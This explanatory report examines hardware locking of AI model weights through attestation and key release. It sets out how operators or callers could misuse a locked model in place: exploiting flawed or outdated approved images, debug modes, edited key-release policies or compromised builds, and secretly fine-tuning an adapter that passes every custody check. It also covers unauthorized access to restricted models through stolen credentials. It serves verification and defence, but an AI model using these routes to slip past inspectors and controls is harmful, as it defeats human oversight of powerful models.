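# Misuse of hardware-locked AI models through their own inference and fine-tuning services

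## What locking weights to hardware shows, and what it leaves unknown

Hardware locking controls where an AI model can run. The model's owner stores the model encrypted, and a key service releases the key only to approved hardware running approved software. Someone who copies the encrypted files cannot run the model on other hardware. Companies want this so they can put a valuable model on a customer's machines without handing it over. It also matters to researchers studying how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, because an agreement may require a powerful model to stay in one known data centre.

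Such an agreement would probably also limit how people use the model, and the lock is much less help in enforcing those limits. In-place misuse means using or further training a model in prohibited ways on the machines where it is allowed to run, without copying it. The operator, who runs the data centre, might do this deliberately, tolerate it, or not know about it. The inspector, who checks the operator's compliance from outside, starts with even less information than the operator.

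### How a locked model works

A model's weights are the learned numbers, or parameters, that it uses to process inputs and generate outputs (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In mid-2025, the largest models had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Inference means running the trained model. The machine combines a user's input with the weights in a long series of multiplications and returns the result.

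Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. Developers use it to add skills and safeguards, but it can also remove safeguards. It can change the model's weights directly or produce an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software applies on top of an unchanged base model.

Encryption at rest keeps the weights scrambled in storage, but inference needs them decrypted. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, though Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for AI at this scale. The system therefore has to decrypt the weights, which it does inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host machine's operator cannot read. Intel and AMD build this feature into processors, and NVIDIA builds it into its AI chips.

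Before the weights are decrypted, their owner needs to know what software will receive them. The hardware therefore computes a measurement of the loaded software, which is a hash, or short value, that changes if the software changes. It then signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains the measurement and the mode the software is running in. A key-release policy lists which attested software may receive the decryption key. When the attestation matches the policy, the key service sends the key into the protected environment.

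Locking model weights to hardware is an established idea, and commercial versions are on sale. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the internet standards community's general description of attestation. It includes protecting a machine-learning model as one of its reference cases and lists the customer who bought the device among the possible attackers. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* announce general availability of a design that runs AI workloads in protected environments, on single H100 and H200 chips and in one configuration that joins several H100s.

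### Custody, software and use

An inspector may want to confirm three separate claims about a locked model: that the weights have not left, that only approved software opens them, and that people use the model only as agreed. The IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, similarly tries to verify both that states do not divert nuclear material and that they do not misuse nuclear facilities. Hardware locking was designed to stop the weights from being taken, which is the equivalent of diversion.

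Locking weights to hardware provides good evidence of secure custody against an ordinary thief, but weaker evidence against a state that can attack the chip. A thief who copies everything in the storage system gets only ciphertext, and the key is released only to hardware and software that the policy names. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several gaps. Training normally happens outside a protected environment, so an unencrypted copy may survive from before the encryption step. Someone may have made an insecure backup. A thief can also keep the encrypted files until the key leaks or the cipher is broken. A lock on one copy is not evidence about the others, so an inspector would also need the model's history. The hardware can have flaws too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a count by Intel of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and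 AMD's security technologies of this kind.

Attestation partly supports the software claim, and how much depends on what is measured. In the deployment that *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes, attestation covers the machine image, the permitted container configuration and the startup commands. The image also contains the expected fingerprints of the model files, and a loader compares the weights with them before the model starts. Not every design includes this check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loading program that can open many different models, but an inspector could not tell from a measurement of that program alone which model it opened or whether an adapter was loaded too.

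Even a thorough measurement is evidence only about the system's launch. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says a successful check shows that the system started with approved software in a genuine protected environment. The strength of that evidence depends on the hardware, an up-to-date list of approved software and trust in the chip vendor. Approved software can also have bugs, and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* says the protected environment does not cover vulnerabilities inside the application.

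The lock provides no evidence of how the model is used. The hardware takes its measurement before the first request arrives, so the result is the same whether later requests concern tax returns or a break-in at a power company. Commercial designs also hide use deliberately. Under NVIDIA's published reference architecture for placing proprietary models on customers' premises, the customer controls inputs, outputs and logging, and the model's provider sees neither inputs nor outputs. That privacy suits a hospital handling patient records, but it also means an inspector could not rely on the model's developers to report misuse. They are the people best placed to do so, but they have agreed not to monitor how the model is used.

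An approved program could log each request, who sent it, which model version handled it, and the output. Attestation could then confirm that the logging program had loaded. But the lock works equally well without a log, so somebody has to design logging into the program and an inspector has to examine it.

### Four positions for misuse

In-place misuse can start from four positions, and they differ in what the person has to control.

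The simplest case is a caller with valid credentials, who may be a customer, a customer's employee, or a thief with a customer's password or access token. The caller sends requests through the service's normal interface, and the model answers them. The cryptographic checks described above all verify the machine, not the caller's purpose.

Someone may instead control the software around the model. This includes the parts of the serving stack (the software that takes requests, runs the model and returns answers) that sit outside the protected environment, and the orchestration software that decides which jobs run on which machines. Protected environments are designed to keep secrets from this software even if it is hostile, but they still depend on it to operate. In NVIDIA's design, the orchestration program Kubernetes still schedules and runs the workload. In the design by Pattern Labs and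 Anthropic, host programs launch the protected program and carry all its traffic, and in one variant the service provider decrypts users' requests before passing them on. Whoever controls the host in that variant can read requests, change them or insert new ones. Encrypting requests from the user to the protected environment prevents the reading, but whoever controls the host can still start another approved instance for a party who is not on the customer list, unless the approved program itself checks who is making the request.

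A person who controls code inside the protected environment is in a stronger position, because the weights are unencrypted there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several ways to gain that control: a bug in how the program reads its input, a flaw in a library it relies on, or malicious code inserted while the program was being built. Attestation may pass in all these cases. An attack through a bug happens after launch, so it doesn't change the launch measurement. Code inserted during the build is part of the image, so if reviewers approved the image's hash without noticing the malicious code, the measurement will match their list.

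Attestation also depends on who decides which software is approved. Birkholz and colleagues describe separate roles for supplying the reference values that a good measurement should match, setting the policy for judging the evidence, and relying on the verdict, but they allow one entity to hold several of these roles. An operator who owns the chips, writes the list of approved software and judges the evidence can add a program that fine-tunes the model, and the attestation will then correctly show that approved software is running. The same power can enable theft, because anyone who may edit the key-release policy can in effect decrypt the weights, but an operator can misuse the model in place without stealing them.

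### A facility that passes every custody check

Suppose a facility holds one locked model and 10,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. An agreement permits the operator to serve the model to named customers but forbids offensive cyber operations and undeclared fine-tuning. The inspector receives attestations from every machine and the log of key releases. The inspector also counts the accelerators on site and compares the fingerprint of the stored weights with the one recorded when the agreement began.

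Suppose an employee of an engineering firm on the customer list spends two weeks asking the model how to break into a foreign electricity company's network. The firm's credentials are valid, and its requests are encrypted like every other customer's.

Meanwhile, the operator approves a software update that can train an adapter as well as serve the model. The operator then trains the adapter on 64 accelerators for three days, keeps it encrypted inside the facility, and serves the altered model to a few users.

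Both bans have been broken, but the operator does not have to falsify anything at the next inspection. The stored weights have the right fingerprint because the adapter left the base model unchanged. All 10,000 accelerators are in place. Keys were released only to attested hardware running approved software, and no file the size of the model crossed the network boundary.

A better agreement would let the inspector veto programs on the approved list. To fine-tune the model, the operator would then have to exploit a flaw in approved code or use a general-purpose program that the inspector had approved without noticing that it could train models. This would make the fine-tuning ban harder to evade, but it wouldn't address the case of the engineering firm, which didn't need to change any software.

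In a 30-day month the facility has 7.2 million accelerator-hours available, and the secret training used 4,608 of them, or 0.064 per cent. An inspector trying to find it by adding up computing time would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent of the total.

### Declared and undeclared work

Baker and colleagues, most of them researchers at the policy institute RAND, adapted an IAEA framework into a breakdown of the inspector's job that shows which questions the custody checks missed. It assumes that operators declare what they do with their computing power, through technology that protects commercial secrets. The inspector then has two tasks, checking the declared work and ruling out undeclared work. Each task has two goals, and the table applies all four to the example.

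| Goal | Question at the example facility | What the lock contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A: declarations are accurate | Did the jobs declared as customer service consist of serving the declared model? | Evidence of which software, and in some designs which model files, loaded at launch |
| 1.B: declared work follows the rules | Did any customer use the model for offensive cyber operations? | Nothing |
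| 2.A: known clusters do no undeclared work | Did any of the 10,000 accelerators carry out secret fine-tuning? | Some evidence for this model, if the approved software cannot train and has no exploitable flaw |
| 2.B: no hidden clusters exist | Is there a second site? | A hidden site could not open this model, though it could run others |

The two breaches call for different evidence. The firm's requests went through a service that the operator declared honestly. To find the violation, the inspector needs some way to examine what customers asked and what the model returned, perhaps through an automated test that reveals only a pass or a fail. The fine-tuning is missing from the declaration, so the inspector cannot find it by reading the declaration closely. Baker and colleagues treat a verification scheme as roughly as strong as its weakest goal, because a violator can pick the least protected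 route.

They also limit their scope to large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. About the least that fits this definition is two thousand chips for two months, or 2.88 million chip-hours, which is 625 times the training run in the example. They concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even when deployed on a smaller scale. They suggest that security features on the chips, or devices that intercept the traffic between chips, might extend to small deployments by keeping the weights encrypted and making all uses of the model known. Locking keeps the weights encrypted but does not make all uses of the model known. They expect whistleblowers and power sensors to help less with small deployments, which need few people and whose power use could fall within a sensor's margin of error.

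Methods for detecting training from power use have since improved. As late as April 2026, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study that gave a false-positive rate for such detection. By October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) had shown that a passive meter outside the chip can detect synchronous training, in which the chips update the model in step, hidden in a declared inference workload. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also addresses training concealed in declared serving, using supply-current measurements from an NVIDIA H200. This work is directly relevant to the fine-tuning ban, though a run on 64 of 10,000 accelerators would be hard to detect with a meter that covers the whole building. It helps little with the cyber ban, because a request to attack a network and a request to defend one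 are both inference, and there is no reason to expect their power traces to reveal the purpose.

Other proposals have the same gap. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests proving that no forbidden training took place by verifying every workload in a data centre and showing that together the workloads use its whole capacity. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a data centre's network traffic to address goals 1.A and 2.A, but expressly leaves out 1.B.

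Locking weights to hardware is still useful because it leaves only one place to monitor. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that monitoring a model's use is hard because the inspector must know about every running copy. They suggest preventing the weights from leaving a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely. The means of doing this close monitoring still have to be built. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable if states adopted them today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

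## A reference design for locked inference, and where it can be misused

Pattern Labs and Anthropic published their design for locked inference in June 2025. NVIDIA has its own, for running AI companies' proprietary models on customers' machines, which it last updated in June 2026. Both designs describe how the key reaches an approved program and how the arrangement can fail. They focus mainly on secrecy, so they mostly treat a failure as a leak. An inspector would ask whether the same failure lets someone misuse the model in place, and whether the signed evidence would show it.

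### From encrypted files to an answered request

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume three parties who do not trust one another: the model's owner, a service provider whose machines run the model, and the users who send it requests. Their design has seven steps.

1. The owner encrypts the finished weights with a data key. A key service then encrypts the data key with a second key, which never leaves the service. The encrypted weights can now sit in ordinary cloud storage.
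2. A loader program on the provider's machine launches the protected environment. The environment has no network connection of its own, only a tunnel to programs on the host, which pass its traffic along.
3. The hardware measures the loaded program and signs an attestation. The program has generated a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and the attestation includes the public one.
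4. Through the tunnel, the program opens an encrypted connection to the key service and sends the attestation and the encrypted data key. The service checks the signature and compares the measurement with the key-release policy.
5. If they match, the service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The program recovers the data key, decrypts the weights and loads the model onto the accelerator. Some accelerators have a protected environment too, and for those the program can encrypt the weights again while they travel between the chips.
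7. Users' requests arrive through the tunnel and the answers leave the same way.

The temporary keys stop a hostile host from intercepting the data key. The host relays every message, so it could copy a genuine attestation and present it to the key service, but only the attested program can read the reply.

The generic loading program contains no secrets, because anyone who has the image could reverse-engineer it. An inspector could therefore read its source code without learning how the owner's model works.

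The key service acts only once per launch. After step 5, the model stays unlocked until the machine shuts down. If an inspector withdraws approval on Tuesday, a machine that started on Monday will keep answering requests until somebody restarts it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use of the key service. For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the service offline except when a machine needs to open the weights. An inspector could use the log to count launches. An operator who declares 40 running copies but has 41 key releases on record would have to explain the extra one, perhaps as a restart. The log doesn't record the questions those copies answered. The design also has no check for further training, because fine-tuning was outside its scope.

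### NVIDIA's table of trust

In NVIDIA's architecture, the protected environment is a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer with its own operating system. The model provider builds it and the customer's platform operator launches it. Under NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a verifier first sends the machine a nonce, a fresh random number that the signed evidence must include so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. The evidence covers the processor, the GPU (the accelerator) and the virtual machine's software. The verifier rejects unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features, revoked certificates and a GPU in an unapproved state.

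NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides control among seven parties. The table condenses that division.

| Party | Controls | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, contents of the virtual machine, key-release policy | Defining the approved software | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and operational logs |
| Customer | Approved users, data handling, retention of records | Deciding what data may enter and what to log | Readable weights, model keys |
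| Platform operator | Host machines, firmware, launch, network, monitoring | Availability and correct launch | Readable weights, model keys, memory of the running model |
| Security software provider | Attestation and measurement tools | Correct measurement and enforcement of key release | Production keys, unless it runs the key service |
| Application developer | Gateway, prompt handling, user authorisation | Applying the customer's rules on access and logging | Readable weights, the provider's keys |
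| Key-release authority | Reference values, verifier's policy, key service | Enforcing and auditing the policy | Administration of the host or virtual machine, by default |
| End user | Prompts, files and other inputs | Supplying authorised inputs | Model internals, administrative control |

The last row matters most for in-place misuse. NVIDIA trusts end users to supply authorised inputs. The customer decides who those users are, and the application developer's gateway checks them. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the virtual machine's image contains only the inference server, the attestation client, startup code, GPU libraries, certificate setup and health checks. The list of permitted users is not in the image, so someone at the customer could add a name to it without changing the measurement.

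The table lists no inspector. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the architecture also promotes it as a way to depend less on metered access to AI services. Metering is a nuisance for high-volume customers, but it also means that someone else keeps a record of their use.

The architecture protects the model provider and the customer from each other. NVIDIA states that the architecture does not protect against a malicious image from the provider, vulnerable inference code, an application that logs users' data, or a compromised key-release administrator. NVIDIA also places physical attacks out of scope. These are a different kind of failure because, as with forged attestations, the signed evidence itself may be unreliable.

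The exclusion of malicious images is a serious limitation for an AI agreement, because the party under inspection may well be the model provider. A company that trains a model and runs it in its own data centre would fill most of the rows in the table. NVIDIA has a separate deployment type for AI labs that operate dedicated hosts. It places the infrastructure owner outside the trust boundary but still trusts the lab's own host software and administrators. An inspector worried about the lab's staff would therefore need safeguards beyond this hardware protection.

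### Five openings

The two companies' documents contain at least five relevant openings. All five can lead to both theft and misuse in place, but they differ in what the attestation would show.

| Opening | Misuse in place | Theft | What attestation would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code in the approved program | Yes | Yes | The approved measurement, before and after the attack |
| A debug mode left available | Yes | Yes | A debug flag, if the verifier reads it |
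| An old image still on the approved list | Yes | Yes | The old image's measurement |
| A changed key-release policy | Yes | Yes | The newly approved program, or nothing if the new rule no longer requires attestation |
| A compromised build system | Yes | Yes | The altered image's measurement, which is on the approved list |

Copying a model out of the machine moves far more data than misusing it in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, as much as some 170 million thousand-word answers at about six kilobytes each. An inspector watching the network boundary therefore has a fair chance of noticing the copying but almost no chance of noticing the misuse. However, an attacker inside the environment can avoid moving the whole model by sending out only the data key, typically 32 bytes, and using it to decrypt the files that the operator already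 has in storage.

Flawed code is the hardest of the five for an inspector to see. The approved program has to process whatever reaches it through the tunnel, which the host controls. This includes users' requests and replies to the program's own network queries, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a hostile host could supply those replies. If a bug lets the attacker run code inside the environment, the attacker can query the model directly, bypassing any filter or log in the program. The launch measurement stays the same, and NVIDIA describes the attestation exchange as typically happening once, at startup.

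An attacker may not need a bug to tamper with a program that attestation doesn't measure. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* warns that attestation doesn't cover application programs and data on disk unless the designer adds them to the measured set. An operator could replace an unmeasured serving program without changing the measurement. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, argues that providers need to offer attestation of the whole trusted base, meaning everything the system's security depends on.

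In an attack that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave", the attacker uses an old image with a known security flaw. The owner has withdrawn the image because of the flaw but forgotten to remove it from the key-release policy. An attacker who controls a host can therefore launch it, receive the key and exploit the flaw. The attestation is genuine and identifies the old image, so an inspector can detect the attack by comparing each launch with an up-to-date list of withdrawn images.

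Ordinary maintenance can leave this opening in place. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* includes preserving rollback values among its controls for a new image, which lets the operator return to an earlier version if the new one fails. The operator can safely keep a record of old measurements, but leaving them active in the policy lets the old images keep obtaining the key. If a provider issues a new image each month and keeps the latest 12 active, a flaw fixed only in the newest remains in the other 11.

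Whoever runs a model provider's key-release policy has to remove that provider's old images, because hardware vendors' revocation services don't cover them. NVIDIA, for example, publishes known-good values for its own firmware and drivers, and reports whether its certificates are still valid.

Control of the policy is the most powerful of the five positions, since it requires no flaw in the code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the key service:

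- The owner's account with a cloud provider is the most convenient. An intruder who takes over the administrator's account can find the encrypted weights, edit the policy and decrypt them.
- A machine that the owner controls removes the risk of such policy edits, but the owner then has to build a secure key service and connect to it over an outside network.
- Inside the protected environment, the key never leaves the hardware boundary. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's recommendations for the most dangerous models as effectively requiring this option.

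In NVIDIA's flow, the model provider loads the keys and the policy into a key service on the customer's premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against letting anyone but the provider control the service if only software protects its policy, because whoever hosts it could decrypt the weights. NVIDIA's architecture allows for a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys, which should reduce that risk.

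NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* gives the model provider control of the policy and the customer control of the infrastructure. This division is sensible between two companies, but it gives an inspector no control over the policy when the provider is under suspicion. The provider could approve a version without the content filter for a weekend and then restore the old policy. Attestations from that weekend would correctly identify the unfiltered program, but an inspector who saw only Monday's attestations would find nothing wrong.

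The key service's records are the best place to look for such a change. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* calls for denied requests to be reported with the key's identifier, the policy version and the requester's identity. If the service recorded the same details for successful releases, an inspector who had reviewed version 14 of the policy would notice a key released under version 15. But the operator must be unable to edit those records, which is hard to ensure if the operator also runs the key service.

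A compromised build system inserts the attacker's code before anyone measures the image. The attacker could also be an insider. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if one party alone controls the build, the others cannot know what it added. They also cite a 2016 Black Hat security conference talk that showed that a vendor's website delivered tools for building protected programs over an unencrypted connection, so someone with access to the network could have replaced them during the download.

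### Debug and maintenance modes

Engineers need to look inside a running program to find faults, so hardware makers offer debug modes that relax the protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a program in debug mode can decrypt the weights, an attacker can probably also decrypt them outside the protected environment.

Intel's TDX protects whole virtual machines. The party launching a machine sets its attributes when creating it. According to the documentation of QEMU, an open-source program for running virtual machines, bit 0 of these attributes is the debug switch. When it is on, the host can access the machine's private memory and processor state through calls to Intel's TDX module. *Intel TDX Module ABI*, an overview of the module's interface, describes a machine with debugging on as untrusted and puts performance monitoring in a separate group of attributes.

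QEMU's developers listed support for the TDX debug mode as future work, but an inspector should not rely on the missing support, because an operator who controls the host can add it. The signed attestation report is a better safeguard. Intel includes the debug and performance-monitoring settings in it, so the key service can refuse any machine whose debug bit is on.

AMD's equivalent technology, SEV-SNP, attaches a set of rules called a guest policy to the virtual machine at launch. docs.rs' *SnpPolicy*, the documentation for a software library that reads this policy, lists a debug field. This field controls whether the host may use two debugging commands described in AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), one that decrypts the virtual machine's memory and one that encrypts it. With both, the host can read and alter the memory, so debug access allows misuse as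 well as theft.

AMD's signed report also includes the guest policy, as shown in IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft standard for describing the expected contents of such reports. Both Intel and AMD report the debug setting in a field separate from the launch measurement, so an approved image has the same measurement whether it is launched in debug mode or normally. A key service that compared only the measurement would send the key in both cases. In AMD's older SEV technology, by contrast, changing any bit of the guest policy produced a bad measurement, according to QEMU's documentation.

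NVIDIA's GPUs have three modes: CC-Off, in which none of the special protections are active; CC-On, in which all of them are; and CC-DevTools, for developers who want to measure how their code performs. NVIDIA's descriptions of CC-DevTools don't quite agree. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the encryption paths stay on and only the performance counters become available, but NVIDIA's developer site describes the mode as having its security protections disabled. Under either description, the key service should refuse a GPU in this mode.

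The GPU does not enforce that refusal itself. In CC-On mode, the driver accepts no work until the attestation software or a user sets a "GPU-Ready" bit. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the bit is set automatically in developer-tools mode, so the GPU can start work before anyone has checked it. NVIDIA adds that a GPU in this mode is clearly identified and fails attestation. The failed attestation protects the model only if the key service checks the GPU's evidence as well as the processor's.

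A sound key-release rule therefore has at least four conditions. The measurement must be on the current approved list, the processor's debug bit must be off, the GPU must be in CC-On mode, and the nonce must be the one the verifier just sent. NVIDIA's acceptance tests cover much of this. Testers try an unapproved image, altered launch settings and a GPU in the wrong mode, and the machine should receive no key in each case. They also try remote login, debugging and memory dumps from the host. The test for unapproved images would catch a withdrawn version only if the tester tried one.

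Data centres also need access for routine maintenance. Many servers have a small management processor that lets technicians control the whole machine remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's GPUs block any path from this processor to customers' data and let it read only basic information about the card's health. The GPUs also disable the hardware debugging port in confidential mode. NVIDIA turns off remote login in the virtual machine, but allows for "break-glass" emergency access with separate approval.

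An inspector would need to know how that emergency path works. If technicians have to launch a different image to use it, the inspector will be able to tell from the changed measurement. If the path is built into the approved image, using it will not change the measurement, and the inspector will have to rely on the access records.

These restrictions make verification harder. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that CC-On disables performance counters because someone could use them to infer what the device is doing. An inspector would want to use the counters for the same purpose, to tell training from inference. Enabling them would mean running the GPU in a mode that a careful key service rejects.

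### Two requests, one measurement

Even with all five openings closed, attestation would not expose the engineering firm from the earlier example. Its machine starts at 8:00. At 10:00 an employee asks the model to check the firm's own firewall settings for mistakes, which the agreement permits. At 11:00 the same employee asks for a plan to break into a foreign electricity company, which the agreement forbids. Even an inspector who demanded a new attestation after each answer would not detect the forbidden request from the attestations.

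| Evidence | After the permitted request | After the forbidden request |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement (shortened) | 7c1e…a9 | 7c1e…a9 |
| Processor debug bit | Off | Off |
| GPU mode | CC-On | CC-On |
| Nonce | 4410 | 9027 |
| Key releases since launch | 1 | 1 |

Only the nonce differs, and the inspector chose it. Some notation makes the reason clear. Let P be the program, c its launch settings and H the hash function. The measurement is

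m = H(P, c).

If W stands for the weights and x for a request, the answer is

y = P(W, x).

The request x appears in the second formula but not in the first. Someone who knows P exactly can work out how the machine would handle any request, but not which requests it received.

Traffic records add a little information. The *Security and Privacy FAQ* from Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models inside protected environments, lists what the company can still see: network addresses, timing, the amount of data, the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), the model's name and the time of each request. The two requests here come from the same firm, an hour apart, and could easily be the same length, so these records may do little to distinguish them.

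Tinfoil's chat product also reports when a conversation triggers one of its safeguards, without revealing the conversation to the company. This evidence is more promising because the program P does the checking. If P contains a filter for offensive cyber requests, the measurement can confirm that the filter loaded, and the report can show an outsider that the filter found something. The inspector still needs to know how often the filter misses a forbidden request, which the measurement cannot establish. A program could also keep a full usage record, but someone would have to decide who holds it.

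### What the usual defences fix

To address most of the five openings, defenders of these designs recommend smaller images, builds that others can reproduce, and approval by more than one party.

A small image has fewer places for bugs, and an inspector looking for hidden training code has less to read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty base, adding only the libraries that the program needs and auditing whatever remains. But NVIDIA acknowledges in *Limitations and Open Questions* that the model provider must maintain a full operating system image or a tightly controlled equivalent, whereas a container would need only a thin layer. The inference software may also be built on PyTorch, which supports training as well as inference. Removing every function capable of training would take deliberate work, and an attacker who could run new code inside the environment might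 add the missing functions back.

Reproducible builds can reveal a compromised build system. One party publishes the finished image, and the others rebuild it from the same source code and compare the results. Every stage must be repeatable, from compiling the program to packaging and measuring the image. If the results differ, someone has changed something or the process is not fully reproducible. Where exact repetition is impossible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest analysing the finished program to see whether it matches its source, or using an image that a third party has built and checked.

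Matching builds are strong evidence that nobody tampered with one party's build machine, but weaker evidence against a problem that all the parties share. If they all use the same compromised compiler, they will all produce the same compromised image. A mistake in the source code will also appear in every copy. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's GPU protections, concludes that the vendor's proprietary components still make analysis difficult. An inspector could rebuild the program that loads the model and still have to take much of the GPU's own software on trust.

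NVIDIA expects less sharing of source code than Pattern Labs and Anthropic do. It thinks the parties can usually agree on signed software, measurements, permitted network paths and logging rules without unrestricted access to each other's code. It acknowledges that high-assurance deployments may need source review, outside audits or reproducible builds, especially where code handles customers' data. A deployment under an agreement between rival states would surely need that level of assurance.

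To keep any one party from controlling the policy, the key service could refuse any new measurement until the model's owner, the operator and the inspector had all signed it. No single party could then approve an unfiltered version, even temporarily. This protection fails if one party can bypass the signature requirement, for example if the operator can replace the key service or rewrite its rules.

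Joint approval also slows security fixes. In NVIDIA's architecture, a change to the kernel, a driver or the inference server produces a new measurement, which needs approval before production keys become available again. If an urgent fix has to wait a week for the inspector's signature, the operator must either shut the service down or keep running a version with a known flaw. A reasonable compromise would require every party's consent to approve an image but let any one party withdraw approval. A flawed version could then lose access to the key within minutes, although machines already running it would need a restart. The operator might well refuse, because this would let a rival's inspector stop its service from starting again.

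## Valid credentials in the wrong hands: Claude Mythos Preview and Azure OpenAI

Once an approved program has unlocked the weights, a separate and usually much simpler check controls who may send it requests. Many AI services use an API key, a secret string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request. Anyone who has the key can use the service, which logs the requests under the customer's account and bills the customer for them.

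Outsiders got into Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI in roughly this way. Neither company has reported losing any model weights.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and around 40 other organisations.

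Two weeks later, on 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen. The evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

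One forum member reportedly worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly combined this person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train AI, and guessed the model's web address. When Fortune (2026) covered the breach on 2 April, the hacking group Lapsus$ was claiming to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data.

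Bloomberg's source said the group used Mythos regularly but not for cybersecurity, reportedly to avoid detection. The group said it was motivated by curiosity. The source also claimed the group could access other unreleased Anthropic models. All of these claims come from the group's side.

At the time, Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and that it had no sign of activity beyond that vendor or of any effect on its own systems. It did not confirm the group, the starting date or what anyone had asked the model.

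Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, gave more detail. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an outside tip in April led Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling vendors who had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and had used models outside their assigned work. They could access models this way for several weeks, including Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, adds that the flaw was in a data collection platform and that the requests did not pass through the production API. The contractors did not access model weights or customer data.

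This is probably the incident that Bloomberg reported. The month, the model and the vendor route all match, and the two weeks match the time between the announcement and Bloomberg's story. But Bloomberg's source described borrowed credentials and a guessed address, while Anthropic described a flaw that yielded a key, and neither account of the *Risk Report* connects the two. The dates are also a small problem, because Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* on 23 April that the group still had access. That article cited Bloomberg, so it may only repeat what was true two days earlier. If there were two incidents, people reached the same restricted model through vendors twice within a month.

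In September, Anthropic (2026) published a threat intelligence report on cases of misuse from December 2025 through August 2026. All the cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The report describes only some of the cases Anthropic knows of, so the absence of Mythos from it is weak evidence that nobody misused that model.

Hardware locking would not have stopped any of this, because a properly attested machine would have processed the forum members' requests. An inspector who collected attestations throughout those two weeks would have found them all valid.

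Usage records were more promising, but those from the vendor platforms were incomplete. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers, the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, did not run on its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people used those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The software flag that turned off the filters also turned off logging of anything they would have caught. But the transcripts survived, so Anthropic could later use another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message people had sent.

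That search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is somewhat encouraging for an inspector, since it shows that a company can search a very large archive months later. But the search was for dangerous biology, and a transcript's text doesn't show who typed it. If a contractor's friend had asked for help with a spreadsheet, the transcript would have looked like any other.

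The tip from outside matters for the same reason. The Bloomberg group talked to a journalist and gave a demonstration. A quieter group that also kept to harmless requests might have gone on for much longer. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that China had already got in, but his only evidence was that a random online forum had managed it.

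### Storm-2139

Microsoft sells cloud access to OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI Service. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' API keys to generate illicit content, according to its legal complaint, as summarised in ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft found that thieves had collected the keys from public websites and used them to make thousands of harmful images with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator.

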